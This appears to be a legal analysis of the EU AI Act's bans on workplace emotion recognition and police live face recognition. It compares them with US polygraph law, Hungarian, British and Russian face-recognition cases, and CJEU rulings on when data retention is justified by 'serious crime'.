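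A call-centre platform may analyse both sides of a conversation, according to CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*. An employer that wants to know when customers are angry must therefore keep the software from assessing the staff who answer them. The Commission would allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results never reach the personnel department and don't affect the employment relationship. This allowance appears nowhere in the Act or its recitals, as *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out, so a court could reject it.

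The Commission gives almost exactly this example of emotion recognition in schools, with software inferring from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent. Preventing an injury is a safety purpose. But assessing every student all day to catch a rare fight is hard to reconcile with the limits on time and scale, and a teacher in the corridor may prevent the same fight. A detector that reacts to shouting or a blow without inferring anger needs no exception, because it falls outside the definition of emotion recognition. Schools therefore have a reason to buy this less intrusive product, provided the vendor is not calculating anger scores in the background.

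Typed messages fall outside the emotion-recognition rules only as long as those rules are limited to biometric data, and an Italian decision has raised some doubt about that limit. Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, sells employers a plug-in for the chat programs Slack and Teams that estimates stress from the wording of messages. Workers choose whether to use it. The employer cannot see individual results, but can request a weekly report on overall stress levels if at least ten workers take part. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, did not establish any breach in its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026). Only one employer had ever received a report, and that employer could not identify anyone from it.

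The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, nevertheless warned Myndoor that future reports would probably break data-protection and labour law, because some employers might be able to identify the people behind the figures. Myndoor's privacy notice gave the purpose as preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance, but the Garante said that Italian employers may not pursue such a purpose because it is reserved for the occupational doctor. It also cited Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, without discussing whether the wording of a message is biometric data. The warning rests on the GDPR and Italian law, so it doesn't overturn the Commission's reading of the ban, but a vendor of text analysis can't treat that reading as permission.

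A wellbeing app that analyses the voice or measures the pulse is harder to defend, because it does use biometric data and the ban has no exception for people who volunteer. The employer could argue that an app it only pays for, and staff use in their own time, is not in the workplace. The Commission makes a similar distinction for language-learning apps, which may read emotions when someone uses them privately but not when a school requires them. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali likewise compared Myndoor's service, without the reports, to health insurance or counselling that an employer buys for its staff.

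The safety claim for the packing-line camera reaches question 4 because accidents harm health. The logistics company would then have to show that angry packers have more accidents, that the software recognises anger, and that guard rails and training are not enough. The claim fails because the camera also reports boredom and low mood, covers everyone for the whole shift and sends the results to managers.

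### Whether the software works

The Act's drafters doubted the technology themselves. Recital 44 refers to "serious concerns" about its scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express them the same way. The Commission's guidelines cite a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* found that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but often show anger in other ways and often scowl for other reasons. A packer squinting at a smudged label, for example, may look angry.

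*Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), states flatly that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data. Taken literally, this would mean the safety exception never applies, since a system that cannot detect an emotion cannot be necessary for safety. The legislators presumably expected some systems to work well enough, so it is sensible to ask for evidence that a system works in the particular job. For a crane operator, that means testing the system in crane cabs, on people doing the work, and comparing its results with accidents and near misses. Accuracy on photographs of actors posing expressions is little evidence of how well it would work there.

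Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the dangerous state is rare. Suppose a steelworks runs 1,000 crane shifts a year and an operator panics in five of them. A camera system detects four of the five but also wrongly flags 5% of the calm shifts. It raises about 54 alarms, of which about 50 are false. These false alarms may be tolerable if they only pause the crane. If they go to a manager, the manager will receive about 50 false reports a year that an operator panicked.

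### What a permitted system still owes

Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, the AI Act requires little of a system that passes the test beyond notifying the people whose emotions it reads. Most other limits on its use come from data-protection law, as they did before the Act.

In 2022 the Hungarian data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €670,000, for using AI to analyse emotions in customer calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found breaches of several main GDPR principles, affecting both customers and employees, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also required the bank to balance interests separately for employees, whose subordinate position made them vulnerable. The authority reached its decision without classifying the voice data as biometric, so the meaning of "biometric" can decide a case under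 the AI Act but make no difference under the GDPR. The decision also protected customers, whom Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act does not cover.

Other rules can be stricter than the Act. Member states may adopt laws more favourable to workers, and the Commission accepts that they could forbid even medical uses of emotion recognition at work. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to implement by December 2026, bars delivery and ride-hailing platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, with no exception for safety.

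### The American lie detector law

In the 1980s the United States had a similar problem with the polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating so that an examiner can judge whether someone is lying. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to request or require lie detector tests. Its exceptions form a closed list. Public employers are exempt, and the federal government may test certain defence and intelligence contractors. Some security firms and drug companies may test applicants for sensitive jobs. Otherwise a private employer may ask for a test only while investigating a specific loss, such as one from theft or sabotage.

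The exception for investigations applies only if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects that employee. Before the test, the employer must give the employee a signed statement that identifies the loss and the grounds for suspicion, and it must keep the statement for three years. The employee may stop the test at any time. Without other evidence, the employer may not dismiss anyone over the result or a refusal. The exceptions for private employers cover only the polygraph, so they don't allow a voice stress analyser.

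The two laws favour nearly opposite interests, since theft is a main ground for an American lie detector test and the Commission rejects it as a ground for emotion recognition. Under the American law, however, employers know which facts to document and inspectors know which documents to request. The AI Act states its exception only as "medical or safety reasons" and leaves the conditions to guidelines. But because the American list is closed, a valuable use that Congress did not foresee in 1988 remains forbidden until Congress changes the law.

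California's legislature passed a stricter bill in August 2026. Assembly Bill 1883 would bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to predict emotions or collect data from the nervous system, according to *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026). Its one exemption covers surveillance that is "reasonably necessary" to comply with federal aerospace, defence and national security rules or contracts. The governor had not signed the bill by 2 October. Because it has no safety exception for reading emotions, the bill would forbid a panic detector in a crane cab, however strong the evidence for it. It would also appear to forbid a headband that detects microsleep from brain waves. Global Workplace Law and Policy cites a case study of such a headband by the EU's workplace safety agency. Under the AI Act, the headband would count as a fatigue monitor and need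 no exception.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have fined anyone under Article 5(1)(f). The Myndoor warning is the closest thing to a decision on it. About 14 months after the ban took effect, UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* complained that much of the industry had issued no recalls or customer warnings.

In September 2026, however, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced that Denmark had completed its first inspections of banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries. The inspections may not have concerned emotion recognition, since the agency also supervises four other bans, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*.

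A complaint under the Act may also do nothing for the worker who makes it. The Workplace Relations Commission, Ireland's employment-rights body, explains in *WRC role under EU AI Act* that such a complaint leads to supervision of the market. A packer who lost her job over an anger score would have to bring her own case under dismissal or equality law, where the use of AI could be relevant.

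## Judging whether police face recognition falls within a serious-crime exception

The AI Act itself sets the conditions for live face recognition by police. Its safety exception for emotion recognition is only a few words long, and the Commission had to supply most of the conditions in guidelines. Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for three aims, and Articles 5(2) to 5(7) set deadlines and require permissions and records. A judge or inspector can check a planned use against this text almost line by line.

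Suppose detectives believe that a man suspected of armed robbery changes trains at a particular station. They want to connect the station's cameras to face recognition software for a week and have it alert officers when he walks past.

### Whether the ban applies at all

The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the ban covers a system only if it identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. If any of these conditions is not met, the system is normally classed as high-risk instead of banned.

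The station cameras identify people remotely because they compare people's faces with a database without those people actively taking part. A gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photo only verifies that she is who she claims to be. Real time includes "near-instantaneous" matching, so the police can't avoid the ban by delaying the footage for a minute. A space is publicly accessible if an undetermined number of people can enter, even if they need a ticket or the owner is a private company. Prisons and border control areas do not count.

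Article 5(1)(h) bans only the use of live face recognition by police, whereas the ban on emotion recognition also covers selling a system, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* shows. A vendor may therefore sell the police a live system that they are not allowed to use.

Recital 33 also preserves identity checks on a person who is present. If someone refuses to give a name when stopped, the officer may use an information system to identify them, and the AI Act requires no prior authorisation. National law on identity checks still applies, but an officer with a phone can identify many people in an afternoon by checking them one at a time.

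### The three aims

Police may use live face recognition only where it is "strictly necessary" for one of three aims. The first is to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons. The second is to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. The third is to find or identify a person suspected of certain serious crimes, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence.

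The wording on terrorism is the loosest, because a threat to life must be imminent but a terrorist threat need only be "genuine and foreseeable". A government that keeps its national alert level high for years could argue that an attack is foreseeable at every football match and Christmas market. Requiring authorisation for each use should prevent this, because the authority must limit the time and place to what is strictly necessary, and a general alert level is weak evidence of a threat to a particular market.

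For suspects, the offence must appear in Annex II of the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The annex lists 16 kinds of offence, including terrorism, murder and grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, drug and weapons trafficking, organised or armed robbery, and environmental crime. The drafters started from the 32 offences in the law on the European arrest warrant and left out about half, among them fraud and corruption.

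A government can bring a listed offence within the exception by raising its maximum sentence, but it can't add an offence to the list. Parliaments also often set high maximums for offences that are usually minor. The list therefore protects people better than the sentence threshold does.

The suspected robber meets both conditions. If the police wanted him for burglary instead, they would have to find him another way, however long the possible sentence.

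### Permissions, deadlines and records

Police use of face recognition that has a permitted aim must also meet the remaining conditions, which apply to each of the three aims. Several of these conditions have a weak point that a determined police force could exploit.

| Condition | What the Act requires | Where it may give way |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Use only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual | The Act sets no maximum length for a watchlist |
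| National law | A national statute must allow this kind of use | States may choose any or all of the three aims |
| Impact assessment | The force assesses the effect on fundamental rights before use | The force assesses its own plan |
| Authorisation | A court or independent authority approves each use beforehand | In an urgent case, the force may start first and ask within 24 hours |
| Registration | The force enters the system in an EU database | In an urgent case, registration may follow later |
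| Notification | The force reports each use to two national authorities | Reports leave out sensitive operational data |
| Action on a match | No decision that harms someone legally may rest on the match alone | A hurried officer may simply confirm what the screen shows |

The requirement of a specific target is the hardest to apply. The police in the station case are looking for one man, but forces usually run face recognition against a watchlist. The Act does not state whether a judge may approve a list of 500 suspects in one decision. The wording suggests that each person on the list must qualify, so the police would need evidence for all 500. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission's guidelines do not require a single target when the police are trying to prevent a terrorist attack.

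The authority that approves the use must have "objective evidence or clear indications" that the use is necessary and proportionate. For the station, detectives would have to explain why they expect the man there, why a week is long enough but no longer than needed, and why officers with his photograph could not find him. The Commission accepts the urgent route only where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the authority then refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

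According to the Future of Privacy Forum, two qualified people must separately confirm a face recognition match before anyone acts on it.

### What turns on "significant delay"

If the police record the station's footage and search it the next day, most of these conditions no longer apply. Under the Act, this is "post" remote biometric identification, which is classed as high-risk. Article 26(10) governs how police use it.

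Under that provision, the police may search recorded footage for a person suspected or convicted of any criminal offence. The provision has no list of offences and no minimum sentence. The police need approval from a court or an administrative authority, but may ask for it up to 48 hours after starting. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. A detective who has a clear image of a shoplifter can therefore run it against a database of police photographs without approval, although matching the same face live in the shop's doorway would be illegal.

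Article 26(10) limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. It bans untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of an offence, or a missing person. Police must also document each use in the police file.

A "significant delay" separates the two regimes, but the Act does not define it in minutes or hours. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them, so ten minutes might be enough at a ticket barrier but far too short at a three-hour concert.

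According to Recital 32, the Act treats live use more strictly because it leaves little time to check a result before officers act. That reason is sound for mistaken arrests but weaker for the other harm the recital describes, which is deterring people from taking part in demonstrations. Someone who fears a fine for marching has as much to fear if police identify her days later as she does if they identify her during the march. Police can also learn more from recorded footage than from a live alert, since they can trace one person through weeks of it.

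Like the other high-risk duties, the weaker safeguards in Article 26(10) start only in December 2027, and later still for some police systems already in use. Until then, police who search recorded footage must follow the national laws that implement the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which allows them to process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary and where the law authorises it.

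### Which states have opted in, and who is outside the ban

Police may use live face recognition in public for any of the three aims only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. The law must state which of the aims police may pursue, for which offences, and who approves each use. The state must notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days.

By late 2026, national rules varied. In Germany, where the states are mainly responsible for policing, Hesse amended its police law in December 2024 and started live face recognition around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. Sweden's government has proposed a statute for live recognition. Hungary widened an older face recognition law that was not written to fit Article 5. The ban does not bind Denmark's police and only partly binds Ireland's, because both countries have special positions in EU justice policy.

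The Future of Privacy Forum expects national laws to diverge, because the states define the offences themselves and have no common definition of serious crime. A suspect could be subject to live identification in one country but protected from it in a neighbouring one. The opt-in makes such differences possible, but no state may allow live use beyond the three aims.

This ban does not cover organisations other than the police if they act on their own behalf. A supermarket that matches customers' faces against its own list of suspected thieves must comply with the GDPR now and with the high-risk rules once they apply, but not with Article 5(1)(h). If the police supplied the list and received the alerts, the supermarket would probably be acting on their behalf, and the ban would apply. The Future of Privacy Forum gives another example from the guidelines. If a country treats the search for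 missing people as an administrative matter, the search is not law enforcement, so the GDPR applies instead of the ban.

### Hungary's petty offences

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed three laws together. The governing parties, Fidesz and its ally KDNP, passed the changes with votes from Mi Hazánk and Jobbik. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026), a report on an appeal by six civil-society organisations, explains how the changes were connected.

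A 2021 "child protection" law forbade giving anyone under 18 access to content that depicts homosexuality or gender change. The first of three later changes extended this prohibition to public assemblies, and the police used it to ban Pride marches. The second made it easier to punish people who attended a banned march, with fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The third allowed the police to use automated face recognition for any petty offence, which now included attending a banned march. The organisations thought this third change was obviously meant to frighten people away from the marches in Budapest and Pécs.

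Article 5(1)(h) cannot be read to allow live face recognition for identifying people who attend a march. Its serious-crime exception covers only offences that are listed in Annex II and carry a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. Attending a march is not on that list, and the penalty was a fine. The dispute was therefore about whether the ban applied to the Hungarian system.

Hungary could argue that its system was not live, because police submitted an image and a forensic institute compared it with a database of official photographs. Digital-rights groups argued that the process was fast enough to count as real time and would deter people in the same way as live cameras. The Commission's rule of thumb, which depends on whether the person is still there when identified, supports the groups' view if police identified marchers during the march, since people stay at a march for hours.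 If police matched the images the next day, the system would have been a "post" system and outside the ban.

Hungary's second possible argument was that attending a banned march is a petty offence, which Hungarian law treats separately from crimes. The Act defines law enforcement by reference to criminal offences, so identifying the marchers might not count as law enforcement, and the Act's ban would not apply. That result would be perverse, because police would have more freedom to use face recognition for less serious offences. The argument would probably fail in court, because the CJEU held in a 2021 case on Latvian traffic penalty points that "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU data-protection law and can include what a country calls an administrative offence. The argument could also hurt Hungary's case, since Article 26(10) requires a link to a criminal offence for searches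 of recorded footage as well.

The Commission said in 2025 that it was examining the Hungarian changes, but its court case concerned the 2021 law on content. The CJEU ruled in April 2026 that the law's ban on depicting homosexuality to minors breached EU law. The ruling removed much of the justification for banning the marches, but it did not settle whether the face recognition was lawful under the AI Act.

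Well over 100,000 people joined the Budapest march in June 2025 despite this power and the police ban. The police announced afterwards that they would not fine participants, but the six organisations complained of criminal proceedings against organisers, who had exercised their right of peaceful assembly.

Viktor Orbán lost the election of April 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. Vatai (2026), in *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”*, reported that the police found no reason to ban that June's march, although the laws they had used the year before were still in force. The six organisations did not want to rely on the new government's restraint. They asked parliament to repeal the rules on assemblies and fines, restore the earlier face recognition law, and then consult the public on how serious an offence should be before police may use the technology.

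On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to change the child protection law. The new text protects minors from material that can seriously impair their development and no longer bans the "portrayal" or "promotion" of sexual and gender diversity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). Human-rights advocates welcomed the vote but saw decisive gaps, Bayer reported in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026). A month earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had warned that more changes were needed.

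The vote changed what minors may see. The power to use face recognition for petty offences is in a different statute and never depended on the child protection law. As of early December 2026 there is no known repeal of that power, so it should be treated as still in force. With the Pride ban gone, it still covers every other petty offence, and a later parliament could create a new offence for a different kind of march.

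### A cardboard figure on the Moscow underground

The European Court of Human Rights had considered a similar use of face recognition two years before Hungary changed its law. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing prison, holding a banner about the case. Police found photographs and a video of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the underground about a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration.

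Glukhin said the police must have used face recognition, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through the station cameras. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology or give him access to any record. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court accepted his account, noting how quickly the police had found him and that the government did not deny using the technology.

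The court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It called face recognition highly intrusive and required the strongest justification for using it live. Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, so identifying and arresting him met no "pressing social need".

A defence of the Hungarian law would rest on the distinction between live and recorded footage, and the judgment weakens that distinction. The search of the Telegram pictures was a "post" use in the AI Act's terms, and the court condemned it together with the live search. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state, so a government that searches footage only after a "significant delay" may still lose in Strasbourg if it uses face recognition on peaceful protesters over a minor offence. The judgment gives no guidance on violent suspects, because the court's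 reasoning depended heavily on how trivial Glukhin's offence was.

### Britain: who is on the list, and where the cameras go

The United Kingdom has no counterpart to Article 5(1)(h). Police in England and Wales have relied on their general power to prevent and detect crime, together with data-protection and human-rights law, official codes and their own policies.

Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged this arrangement after South Wales Police scanned crowds on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He believed that the cameras had captured his face both times. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, finding that the existing rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom they put on the watchlist and where they placed the cameras. The watchlist could include anyone about whom the force wanted intelligence,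 which could be almost anybody. The court did not require a new statute, but it also found faults in the force's data-protection assessment and in its checks for bias by race and sex.

Bridges also argued that the police should weigh the benefits of the cameras against the effect on everyone they scanned, not only on him. The court rejected this argument, holding that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because many other people experience it too. The AI Act takes the opposite approach in Recital 32, which treats the effect on "a large part of the population" as one of the main reasons for the ban.

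After *Bridges*, a force could comply by writing a better policy. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, wrote one, which Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged. Thompson, a community worker who tries to keep young people away from knife crime, had been stopped near London Bridge in 2024 when the system mistook him for someone else. Carlo runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy still let officers put cameras almost anywhere in London, leaving the "where" question from *Bridges* unanswered. The High Court's 2026 ruling did not end police use of face recognition, which the government was still promoting in November.

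A policy is a weak limit because the police write it and can rewrite it, and neither case could fix that. The limits in the AI Act are harder to change, so Hungary's government, for example, would have had difficulty adding marching to the offences listed in Annex II.

### One arrest per 2,700 people

In the Metropolitan Police's pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, about 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers arrested 173 of them, or roughly one in 2,700.

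Commuters walk the same street many times, so the number of different people was probably well below 470,000. An arrest does not mean a conviction, and the police would eventually have found some of the 173 people arrested without the cameras. If the system wrongly flagged one passer-by in 10,000, it would have produced 47 false alerts alongside the arrests, and officers would have stopped some of the people wrongly flagged.

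Comparing the pilot with the EU rule would require knowing what each person was wanted for. The table applies the EU list to the kinds of offences for which British police seek people, and gives the maximum sentences in England and Wales.

| Offence | Maximum sentence | Would it meet the EU list? |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | Life | Yes |
| Causing grievous bodily harm with intent | Life | Yes |
| Supplying heroin or cocaine | Life | Yes, as drug trafficking |
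| Robbery | Life | Only if organised or armed |
| Burglary of a home | 14 years | No |
| Theft | 7 years | No |
| Assault causing actual bodily harm | 5 years | No |
| Non-fatal strangulation | 5 years | No, unless the injury is grievous |
| Carrying a knife in public | 4 years | No |
| Failing to appear in court | 12 months | Only if the original charge qualifies |

Every offence in the table except the last passes the four-year test, but about half of those fail the EU rule because they are not on its list. A British law that copied only the sentence threshold would therefore allow live searches for shoplifters. The same problem has arisen in surveillance law, in cases about access to phone and internet records.

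If a quarter of the Croydon arrests had been for listed offences, the police would have made about 43 qualifying arrests, or one for every 11,000 passers-by. The true share could be higher or lower. Even the qualifying arrests might have failed the EU's other conditions, because an operation that searches for everyone on a long watchlist is hard to describe as a search for a "specifically targeted individual".

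### The case for wider use

The police have good answers to these figures. Officers may already arrest on sight anyone on a properly made list of wanted people, and the camera only makes officers more likely to see them. The Metropolitan Police immediately delete the biometric data of passers-by who trigger no alert. The police can say that, for the other 2,699 people, the experience differs little from walking past an officer who has memorised some photographs.

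Policing without face recognition also intrudes on people. Officers may visit the homes of a suspect's relatives, or stop people in the street because they resemble a description. A camera that produces one false stop for several correct arrests may bother fewer innocent people than an officer working from a vague description, though this depends on the camera's error rate and on whether it makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups.

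The EU list also leaves out people whom the public would expect the police to look for. One example is a man who has strangled his partner without causing grievous injury. Researchers treat strangulation as a warning sign for domestic homicide, but under the Act police could use live face recognition to find him only by showing an imminent threat to her life or safety. The same applies to a convicted sex offender who has broken the conditions of a court order. A legislature could cover these cases by adding the offences by name, which would be much narrower than allowing a search for anyone wanted for any offence.

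The police case leaves out the effect of having the cameras there permanently. An officer who has memorised photographs can remember perhaps a few dozen faces and works only for a shift, while a fixed camera can compare every passer-by with thousands of faces every day. Adding another category to the camera's list also takes almost no effort, and the Hungarian law shows how quickly a legislature can make such an addition.

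### The plans of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that it would replace the existing patchwork of rules with a statute. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to a public consultation, promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use face recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over the work of the existing overseers and have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The framework would also aim for consistency between police and private users, which is not an aim of Article 5(1)(h).

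The Home Office's announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), credits the technology with helping police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Civil-liberties groups called police use of it "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, while the policing minister accepted that police must use it proportionately.

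When it introduced the plans, the Home Office did not say how serious an offence must be to justify using face recognition. Without a minimum, a requirement that use be "proportionate" would still leave that decision largely to the police and the new body. Parliament could copy the EU's list of offences, write a longer one, or set different thresholds for different uses, so that searching a recorded image needs less justification than scanning a crowd. A longer list combined with independent approval of each location would address much of the police's argument and answer the two questions in *Bridges*.

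Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports that the Scottish government intends to make sure police face recognition is lawful before any deployment starts. Forces in England and Wales, by contrast, introduced the technology in what the article calls a "legal vacuum". Scottish police go without a useful tool in the meantime, but the Scottish parliament can decide which offences justify using it before any force has cameras, staff and arrest figures to defend.

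## Setting the threshold for serious crime in surveillance law

The AI Act specifies which crimes justify live face recognition: the offence must be on a list and carry a maximum sentence of at least a set length. In 2006, when the EU first required companies to store phone and internet records for the police, it let each country define "serious crime". Governments, police forces and courts have argued about the term since.

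Traffic and location data show who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what people said. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 makes these data confidential, but Article 15 lets member states make exceptions for purposes such as national security and the prosecution of crime.

### Each country its own definition

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 obliged phone and internet companies to keep communications data for between six months and two years, according to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*. The purpose was to investigate serious crime "as defined by each Member State in its national law". The European Commission's 2011 evaluation found that eight countries required storage for all criminal offences, for crime prevention or on general security grounds, and that four more used the term "serious crime" without defining it.

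In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU declared the directive invalid. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Outcome Paper* (2025) explains that the directive's aim was legitimate but that it covered everyone's communications "without any differentiation, limitation, or exception". The Court also objected that the directive set no objective criterion for which offences justified police access, since it only referred to national definitions.

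National storage laws remained in force. The phone company Tele2 stopped storing records in Sweden within a week of the judgment, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to resume. In Britain, the politician Tom Watson and others challenged a similar law. The CJEU decided both cases in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016). It held that states may not make companies store everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. They may require targeted storage, such as storing data from particular people or places, but only to fight serious crime. The police need approval from a court or independent body before they see the data, except in urgent cases.

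The Court still did not define serious crime, and Britain responded in 2018 by setting a low threshold. For phone and internet records, its law now treats an offence as serious if an adult can get 12 months in prison for it. An offence also counts, whatever the sentence, if sending a communication or breaching someone's privacy is an integral part of it, so sending an abusive text message can be a serious crime for this purpose.

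The idea of targeted storage has proved just as easy to stretch. The campaign group EDRi calls Belgium's and Denmark's targeted storage laws general storage "in disguise", according to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026). The Council of the EU records governments' reasonable reply that the police do not know in advance where a murder will happen, and that storing data only from high-crime areas gives victims elsewhere less protection.

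### Matching the crime to the intrusion

In February 2015 someone in Spain injured a man and stole his wallet and phone. The police asked for the numbers used with the stolen phone over the next 12 days and the names of their holders. The investigating judge refused, partly because Spanish law reserved such data for serious offences, which generally meant those punishable by more than five years in prison. Spain then lowered the threshold to three years, and the appeal court asked the CJEU whether that was high enough.

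In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), the CJEU left open what makes a crime serious and assessed the seriousness of the intrusion instead. Only fighting serious crime can justify a serious intrusion. But the police wanted the name behind a SIM card, which does not reveal whom the owner calls or where the owner goes. The court therefore held that the intrusion was not serious and that fighting crime in general could justify it.

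The Court made the second half of that rule stricter in *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case about thefts, some of goods worth only a few euros. It held that police may access records that allow precise conclusions about someone's private life only in cases of serious crime, even if the records cover a short period.

A murder case then tested whether any crime is serious enough to justify storing everyone's phone location data. An Irish jury had convicted Graham Dwyer partly on such data, which Irish law required companies to keep. The CJEU allows this general storage to counter a serious threat to national security, and the Commission argued that particularly serious crime could count as such a threat. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), the Court rejected this argument because a threat to national security differs in kind from the general risk of crime, however grave the crime.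 It also held that police may not use records stored for national security to investigate serious crime. The Irish courts nevertheless admitted the data as evidence and upheld Dwyer's conviction.

### Three years in Italy

Italy's highest criminal court found the phrase "serious crime" in *Prokuratuur* too vague for Italian judges to apply directly. Parliament therefore set a threshold based on the maximum sentence, as the CJEU (2024) recounts in its judgment on the resulting law. Prosecutors could obtain phone records for any offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and also for serious threats and harassment by telephone. If there was sufficient evidence of the offence and the records were relevant, the judge had to grant the request.

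In late 2021 a prosecutor in Bolzano was investigating the theft of two mobile phones. The Spanish police had wanted names, but this prosecutor asked every phone company for all the data it had recorded since the thefts, including calls, websites visited and phone masts used. The judge doubted that EU law allowed such a deep intrusion over a stolen phone, and pointed out that the three-year threshold would also cover bicycle thefts.

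On 30 April 2024 the Court answered the question from the Spanish case. According to the CJEU's *Privacy and prosecution of serious offences* (2024), member states define serious offences themselves, and a three-year threshold is not excessively low. But member states may not include offences that are "manifestly not serious" given conditions in their society. The judge must therefore be able to refuse a request that involves a serious intrusion when the offence is clearly not serious.

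Thomas Wahl, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, writes in eucrim's *ECJ requirements for access to telephone connection data* that the Court reduced the limits on national definitions to a minimum. In his view, it left protection to the judge, whose review is more or less a check against abuse. The word "manifestly" supports his reading, because a judge who only doubts that an offence is serious has no clear ground for refusing access. Even so, the ruling gave Italian judges a power that the text of their statute had denied them. The Court did not say how the Bolzano judge should use that power in the case at hand, which concerned the theft of two phones.

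In October 2024, the CJEU ruled on a case in which Austrian police had seized and tried to unlock the phone of a man who received a parcel of cannabis. According to Agence Europe's *Police access to personal data on mobile phones*, the court held that police may access a phone's contents even when the crime is not serious, but the access must be proportionate and, except in emergencies, a court or independent authority must approve it first. This rule is looser than the one for call records, although a phone's contents usually reveal more. The best explanation is that a different directive governs phones in police hands.

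### Does the copyright case retreat?

On the day of the Italian judgment, the Court also decided *La Quadrature du Net II*, on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. In France, copyright holders collect the IP addresses of connections they see sharing pirated films or music, and internet providers supply the subscribers' names. An authority long known as Hadopi then sends the subscribers warnings. A subscriber who ignores them risks a fine of up to €1,500 for failing to secure the connection.

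In 2020 the Court treated the general storage of IP addresses as a serious intrusion, because combining them with other data can reveal what a person does online. It therefore let states require such storage only to combat serious crime or comparable or greater dangers. The 2024 judgment allows it for combating crime in general, provided that the storage arrangements rule out precise conclusions about private life. To ensure this, providers must keep IP addresses strictly apart from their other records, which the Court calls watertight separation.

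La Quadrature du Net, the campaign group that brought the case, regards this as a reversal. Its *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) argues that the Court now treats storing IP addresses as harmless by default and serious only in certain cases. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that scholars disagree over whether the judgment is a turnaround, a refinement, or a ruling confined to its context. Rojszczak (2024), in *Data retention in the light of copyright infringements*, notes that the Court's previous cases on general storage concerned serious crime or national security.

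The Hadopi judgment applies the principle of *Ministerio Fiscal*. If an IP address can reveal only a person's name, the intrusion is small and a minor offence can justify it. The Court also required independent review before Hadopi links a repeat suspect's name to the works shared, because a list of films can reveal someone's politics or sexuality.

But the Court now measures the intrusion by what an authority can learn if everyone respects the separation of the records, rather than by what it could learn by combining them. In *Tele2*, the Court had treated the storage of everyone's data as a harm in itself, which strict rules on access could not remedy. The 2024 judgment retreats from that position, although so far only for IP addresses.

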